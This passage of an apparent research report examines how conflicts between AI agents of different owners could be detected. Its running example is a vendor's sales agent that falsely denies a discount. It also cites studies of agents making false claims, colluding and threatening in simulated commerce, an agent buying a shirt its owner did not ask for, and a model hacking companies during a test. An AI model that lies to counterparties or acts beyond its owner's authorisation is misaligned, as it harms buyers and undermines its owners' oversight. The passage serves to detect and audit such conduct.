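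Requiring more detail in reports also creates problems. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a competitor's agent just to make the competitor disclose confidential information. They suggest protecting privacy by using broad categories instead of free text in standard reports. This would make reports safer to share, but a report on a case that fits no category would lack the description needed to understand it.

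### Reasons to stay silent

A buyer that discovers the false statement has little reason to report it, because reporting it would cost more than the $40 at stake. Other customers might save far more if the report stopped the practice, but the buyer would receive none of that money.

The vendor has more to lose. Suppose admitting the problem would mean refunding $2 million, and there is a 1% chance that anyone would discover it otherwise. If the vendor cares only about money, the penalty for concealment, on top of the refund, would have to reach $198 million before hiding the problem cost as much on average as admitting it. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a $2 million penalty would be enough. Reporting duties therefore work poorly for conflicts that outsiders can hardly ever detect, even when the fines are large.

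The companies that make agents and models have similar motives. Ezell and colleagues say that developers have poor incentives to share what they learn from incidents. Hennis says that a company may prefer to argue that an unclear case falls below the threshold, because filing a report can look like an admission of fault. To reduce this fear, the Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. SAFE has no formal legal protection for members that disclose damaging information, although an Nvidia security executive told Axios that the proposal had met very little resistance.

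Companies can also be slow to report when they intend to tell someone. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach of the Australian Medicare portal to inform the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. So roughly two months of the three-month delay probably passed before OpenAI discovered the breach. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

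Aviation shows that rules can reduce some of these fears. Pustozerova and colleagues cite an EU regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and generally avoids punishing people for honest mistakes. A similar scheme might persuade a vendor to report a fault in its sales agent, especially if the agent had misread the price file. It would be less likely to persuade a vendor that knowingly profited from the lie, and it could not help a buyer that never noticed the overpayment.

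## Monitoring that could reveal conflicts

Somebody has to find the false statements that owners don't notice. In the licence renewal, they would have to compare three records that two companies hold. Engineers have proposed many ways to link, sign and store agents' records. Most of these proposals would make the comparison easier, but few include the comparison itself.

### Reconciling the licence renewal

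In accounting, reconciliation means comparing two parties' records of the same transaction and investigating any differences. An auditor with access to both companies could reconcile the renewal in four steps.

1. *Match the interaction.* The auditor finds the entries in both logs that belong to the same conversation. This is easy if both logs contain the same identifier. Otherwise the auditor has to match order numbers, amounts and times, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that different systems' clocks may disagree.
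2. *Compare the terms filed.* Both companies recorded a one-year licence at $400. Their copies of the messages also match.
3. *Compare each claim with its source.* The sales agent claimed that the discount had expired. The source for that claim is the vendor's price file as it stood when the agent replied.
4. *Flag the mismatch.* The auditor notes the claim, the entry that contradicts it and the $40 difference, then asks the vendor to explain.

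| Comparison | Buyer's log | Vendor's records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $400 | $400 | Match |
| Reply about the discount | Expired last month | Expired last month (log) | Match |
| Reply against its source | Expired last month | $40 off until 31 December (price file) | Mismatch |

An auditor who compared only the terms and messages would approve the renewal. The matching logs show that the buyer received what the vendor sent, but both contain the same false sentence. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before a deal closes. That would catch a misunderstanding about the price or the date, but it would miss the false sentence because both agents would correctly confirm $400.

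The mismatch alone doesn't prove that the sales agent lied. The auditor would want to know which version of the price file the agent had opened and what the vendor had told it to do. *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, gives its language-model judge both sides' private instructions and treats them as the only facts. The judge counts invented approvals and false claims about an agent's own budget or limits as lies. An auditor of real deals would need similar documents, and would have to decide in advance whether to count a bluff such as "I can't go below $400" as a lie.

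The vendor could also change the price file before the auditor arrives. To rule this out, the vendor could regularly give an outsider a *hash* of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents but doesn't reveal them. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a prototype that uses hashes to check evidence from several organisations. The prototype accepted two valid sets of evidence and rejected all 13 versions that the researchers had altered or left incomplete. However, it checks whether the evidence is complete, unaltered and in order, so a false statement that was stored properly could still pass.

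### Checking thousands of claims

Software can do much of the checking if it has access to the source records. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. A language model listed the factual claims in each email, and ordinary code compared them with the simulator's event log.

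The agents had no instructions about whether to be honest. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. False factual claims were the main problem in about 65% of those, or roughly 210 emails.

The method probably undercounts false claims. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other language models and looked at 472 disagreements over flagged emails. In 339 of them, one model had missed a checkable claim. The method also made honest statements about cash balances look false, because balances change during the day and the code compared each statement with a single logged value. The researchers therefore left claims about cash balances out of the count. An auditor would have the same trouble with prices that change every hour.

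Intent was much harder to establish. Li and colleagues ran their main classifier on summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims and found no confirmed intent to mislead. The summaries may have omitted any such intent, but an auditor should still expect to count false claims more reliably than lies.

A real auditor would also need each company's cooperation to assemble anything like the simulator's log.

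### Designs for linking and preserving records

Two published standards cover part of the problem. Agent2Agent (A2A) defines how agents exchange messages and tasks, and AP2 defines how they prove that somebody authorised a payment. The table shows which steps from conflict to public record each of six kinds of monitoring would improve.

| Design | Step it helps most | What it misses | Who could run it | Status in late 2026 |
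|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common identifier in both logs | Recognising | Problems nobody is looking for | Makers of agent software, with both owners | In A2A, with optional additions |
| Signed receipts | Reporting | False statements with genuine signatures | The company that receives a message | In AP2 for purchases, otherwise proposed |
| Marketplace or host records | Recognising, and noticing if the host checks claims | Private files and deals made elsewhere | The marketplace or message host | Some hosts keep their own, shared versions proposed |
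| Agent identifiers | Recognising | Agents that pose as people | Operators of identity registers | Signed descriptions in A2A, no standard register |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Reporting and filing | Anything nobody noticed | A neutral body | Proposed for agents |
| Screening of prices and outcomes | Noticing | Isolated lies | Marketplaces, payment firms or regulators | Proposed for agents |

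**Common identifiers.** A2A gives each task its own identifier and gives related tasks a shared one (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). If an accountant noticed the missing discount, they could use the identifier to find the conversation in which the vendor's agent had denied it. The accountant would then be less likely to blame the company's own agent.

A2A's identifiers don't cover what happens inside each company, such as the sales agent's look-up in the price file. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional addition that records which tools and other agents an agent used, and can include a second agent's record inside the first agent's. If the vendor agreed to share this record, the buyer could see that the sales agent had opened the price file. A company called aion has an alternative that sends an identifier to the other side's server, but the company advises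 against that server sending tracing data back, so someone would still have to combine the two companies' logs.

In *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), adding records of how agents planned and passed on their work raised the share of incidents detected from 85% to 100%, and from 33% to 100% in the healthcare cases. The researchers chose both the incidents and the extra records, so these figures may not carry over to ordinary business.

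**Signed receipts.** A company that signs a receipt can't easily deny what it received or did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system called Sello, in which the service that an agent contacts signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner, and publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log. This could expose a purchasing agent that hid its actions from its owner, because the agent doesn't control the receipt.

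In the renewal, the vendor would issue a genuine receipt for a conversation containing a false statement. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) acknowledge the same limitation of their own system in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, where a valid signature doesn't show that the content is correct. The receipt would still strengthen a later complaint. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no incentive to issue receipts.

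Another proposal, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), would have each organisation sign a log of which agent did what, with which model and tool. The receiving organisation would log the actions it allowed, so an auditor relying on that log could miss refused attempts.

**Payment records.** Fortune (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its owner asked it only to find one. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but nothing links the charge to the original request. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* addresses this by linking records of what the owner authorised, what the agent bought and what it paid. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops authentication standards, says the aim is to show whether a purchase stayed within the user's limits.

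The licence renewal did stay within the buyer's authorised limit of $420. *ADRP* (2026), a draft protocol for disputes, distinguishes questions that software can settle using the records from questions about whether the result met the owner's intent. It would settle questions of intent using criteria that the parties had agreed in advance. The buyer could set a criterion such as "apply every discount we qualify for", but nobody could check whether it had been met without the vendor's price rules.

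A marketplace or hosting company that relays messages between agents can keep the whole conversation without asking either side for its log. Reid and colleagues recommend both a shared log that participants can check for tampering and signed records of what each agent did inside its own company.

If the marketplace also required vendors to deposit their discount rules, it could compare the sales agent's reply with those rules before the buyer paid. Shekkizhar and colleagues favour building checks into the protocol or the market's rules because the agents in their study never started such checks themselves. A marketplace that earns its fees from vendors may be reluctant to add these checks, so a regulator or buyers' group might have to insist on them.

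Two well-kept logs with a common identifier might be enough, without a single shared record. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, designed a shared record for businesses' agents but found no proof that it would work better than separate records with equally good evidence. They note that current protocols leave each application to keep its own record of offers, authority and decisions.

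**Agent identifiers.** In A2A, an agent publishes a description of itself called an agent card, which its owner can sign. According to Ghumare, a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but companies still have to decide whether to trust the organisation behind it. A2A has no standard register where they could look up that organisation. Stephens and colleagues mention ERC-8004, a proposal for shared registers of agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

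Identifiers would also help count interactions. A vendor could see how many of its customers sent an agent, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) suggests tracking agents' share of all payments. The count would miss agents that use an ordinary browser and look like human shoppers.

### Looking for patterns and near misses

An analyst can sometimes find a problem by comparing outcomes, without reading any messages. Suppose 1,000 existing customers renew by phone and 900 get the discount, while another 1,000 renew through the sales agent and only 50 get it. No single customer would notice the difference, but an analyst comparing the two groups would see that the sales agent needs investigating.

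There could be an innocent explanation. For example, customers who phone may be more likely to ask about discounts. Screening would also miss the lie if the vendor denied everyone the discount, because then all the prices would look alike. Screening is best used to choose which deals to reconcile. Reid and colleagues also recommend it for detecting collusion.

Near misses could provide evidence before anyone loses money. Suppose the buyer's accountant sees the discount on the vendor's website just before the payment goes through and corrects the price. No current law requires anyone to report this, but a report would help other customers know what to check.

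A neutral body modelled on aviation's confidential reporting schemes could collect such reports, remove the companies' names and publish the pattern. Pustozerova and colleagues call near misses a valuable source of learning, but voluntary reports of them can't show how often conflicts happen.

### A random audit of pooled logs

To estimate how often conflicts happen, researchers would have to sample interactions at random, whether or not anyone had complained. They could draw 3,000 from a marketplace's records, obtain both sides' logs and the relevant source files for each, and compare them for discrepancies.

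If a share *r* of all interactions are conflicts, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 interactions contains none is (1 − *r*)^3000, which is about 5% when *r* is 0.1%. An audit that finds no conflicts would therefore put the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided it detects every conflict in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to about 0.2%.

| Conflicts found in 3,000 interactions | Estimated rate | 95% range |
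|---|---|---|
| 0 | None observed | Below 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.3% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.7% to 1.4% |

An audit that finds no conflicts would be reassuring only if traffic were fairly light. A conflict rate just under 0.1% would mean about 10 conflicts in 10,000 interactions, but about 10,000 in 10 million.

The calculation also assumes that the interactions are independent. If one vendor's sales agent handled all 3,000, the audit would mainly show how that agent behaves. The sample should cover many vendors and products, and the researchers should report separate results for the largest ones. They should also ask the owners in each conflict whether they already knew about it.

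### A test with planted conflicts

An audit finds real conflicts, but if these are rare, there may be too few to show how often owners notice them. Researchers could instead create conflicts, using owners who have agreed that another agent might give theirs false information at some point in the next year. They would arrange 200 such cases, wait to see which owners noticed, and then reimburse any losses.

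If owners noticed 20 of the 200 cases, the noticing rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. The rate outside the test would probably be lower, because people who know that a test is coming tend to pay more attention. The rate might also depend on the size of the loss. Researchers could divide the 200 cases into four groups, from $40 losses to $4,000 ones, but the estimate for each group would be less precise. Five cases noticed out of 50 would give an interval of about 4% to 21%.

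Researchers could learn little about the later steps from the same test. With only 20 noticed cases left, they might see one or two reports. At the capture rate of 0.0003 in the earlier invented example, they would need to plant about 10,000 conflicts to expect three catalogue entries. Studying each step separately would take less effort. For instance, researchers could show other owners clear evidence of a conflict and count how many file a report. Catalogue editors would need to know about the test to keep planted cases out of the public count.

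The planted cases could also test the auditors. Suppose auditors who didn't know which cases were planted found 160 of the 200. They would be detecting about 80% of conflicts, so if they found none in a sample of 3,000, the true rate would be below about 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

### How the results would separate the explanations

| Random audit | Planted conflicts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
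| No conflicts | Owners notice most | Poor noticing is not the problem. If traffic is light, this favours the single-owner explanation |
| No conflicts | Owners notice few | Conflicts are hard to see, but there may be few to miss |
| Several conflicts, mostly unknown to the owners | Owners notice few | Strong support for the visibility explanation |
| Several conflicts, mostly known to the owners | Owners notice most | Cases are getting lost at recognition, reporting or filing |

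If an audit found no conflicts in a market where agents of different owners often deal with one another, that would suggest these agents rarely come into conflict. Neither of the other explanations predicts such an audit result.

The two studies would be most useful together. Suppose a marketplace carries 1 million interactions a year and the audit finds six conflicts in a sample of 3,000. That rate of 0.2% implies about 2,000 conflicts a year, with a plausible range of roughly 700 to 4,400. If catalogues contain three of them, the capture rate is about 0.15%. If the planted test shows that owners notice 10% of conflicts, they would notice about 200 of the 2,000, and 197 of those would not reach a catalogue. Doubling the noticing rate would add only about three entries unless the later steps also improved.

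### Objections to pooling logs

Few companies would let a business partner, let alone a competitor, see trade secrets such as their price files. Eberhardt and Habiba describe a hypothetical case in which an airline's agent negotiates with three competing hotels for 300 rooms. A hotel that learned the airline was still 80 rooms short could raise its price, so each hotel is allowed to see only its own negotiation. The shared record is therefore split into three, and only the airline can connect them.

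An audit of the renewal could respect similar limits, because the renewal involves only one buyer and one vendor. An independent auditor could read the files and tell the companies only whether a claim contradicted its source. But if the auditor rejected the vendor's claim "we can't go below $400", the buyer would learn that the vendor's limit is lower. The companies could agree to keep such results confidential and publish only totals.

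Agents' logs can contain medical details, home addresses and private messages. Researchers could reduce the privacy risk by taking small samples, removing names and deleting their copies afterwards. Companies could also reserve sensitive material for investigators, as Ezell and colleagues recommend. Agoragentic, a small marketplace for agents, says it keeps models' reasoning in restricted dispute files. Its permanent audit log contains only the length of the reasoning, a hash and categories of abuse. An auditor can't reconcile claims from a hash alone, so somebody has to keep the original long enough for an audit.

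Pooling data could raise concerns under competition law, because a pool containing several vendors' current prices could help them to coordinate. The risk is smaller when an auditor compares a buyer's log with a vendor's, since buyers and vendors usually don't compete with each other. Vendors should not see one another's files, and auditors could delay publishing their results and combine them across many companies. A regulator might still want to approve the arrangement first.

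The outside review of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of computing for roughly 1,300 logs, or around $300 each. At that price, reviewing both logs for 3,000 interactions would cost about $1.8 million. But the OpenAI logs recorded long, complicated attacks, and a short conversation about a discount should cost far less to review. If an expert also needed ten minutes per interaction, reviewing all 3,000 would take 500 hours. Sampling keeps the cost manageable because researchers don't have to read every conversation in the market.

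Automatic checks can wrongly flag honest agents. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports an audit of 104 transcripts in which 23% of the software's flags for false claims were wrong. Some of the flagged agents had only repeated a document they had been given or text that a tool had returned. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that gaps in the logs could make a true claim look invented.

False alarms matter more when conflicts are rare. Suppose 3,000 interactions include three real conflicts, and the software finds all of them but also flags 1% of the honest interactions. Only three of its roughly 33 flags would be correct. In a research audit, people could check all 33 cases by hand. The false alarms would be a serious problem if a marketplace automatically suspended every flagged agent.

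Companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer for an audit. Suppose owners responsible for 20% of interactions refuse to take part, and 5% of their interactions are conflicts. If there were no conflicts among the remaining interactions, the overall rate would be 1%, but an audit of volunteers would find none. Researchers should therefore publish the share of traffic they couldn't examine. A marketplace could also make random audits a condition of joining.

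Researchers can also test a vendor without its logs. They could send purchasing agents to ask about the discount and compare the replies with invoices from customers who received it. Fifty identical false replies would be hard to dismiss as a single mistake. However, the test would not show why a sales agent gave a false answer, and some vendors might object to the test purchases.
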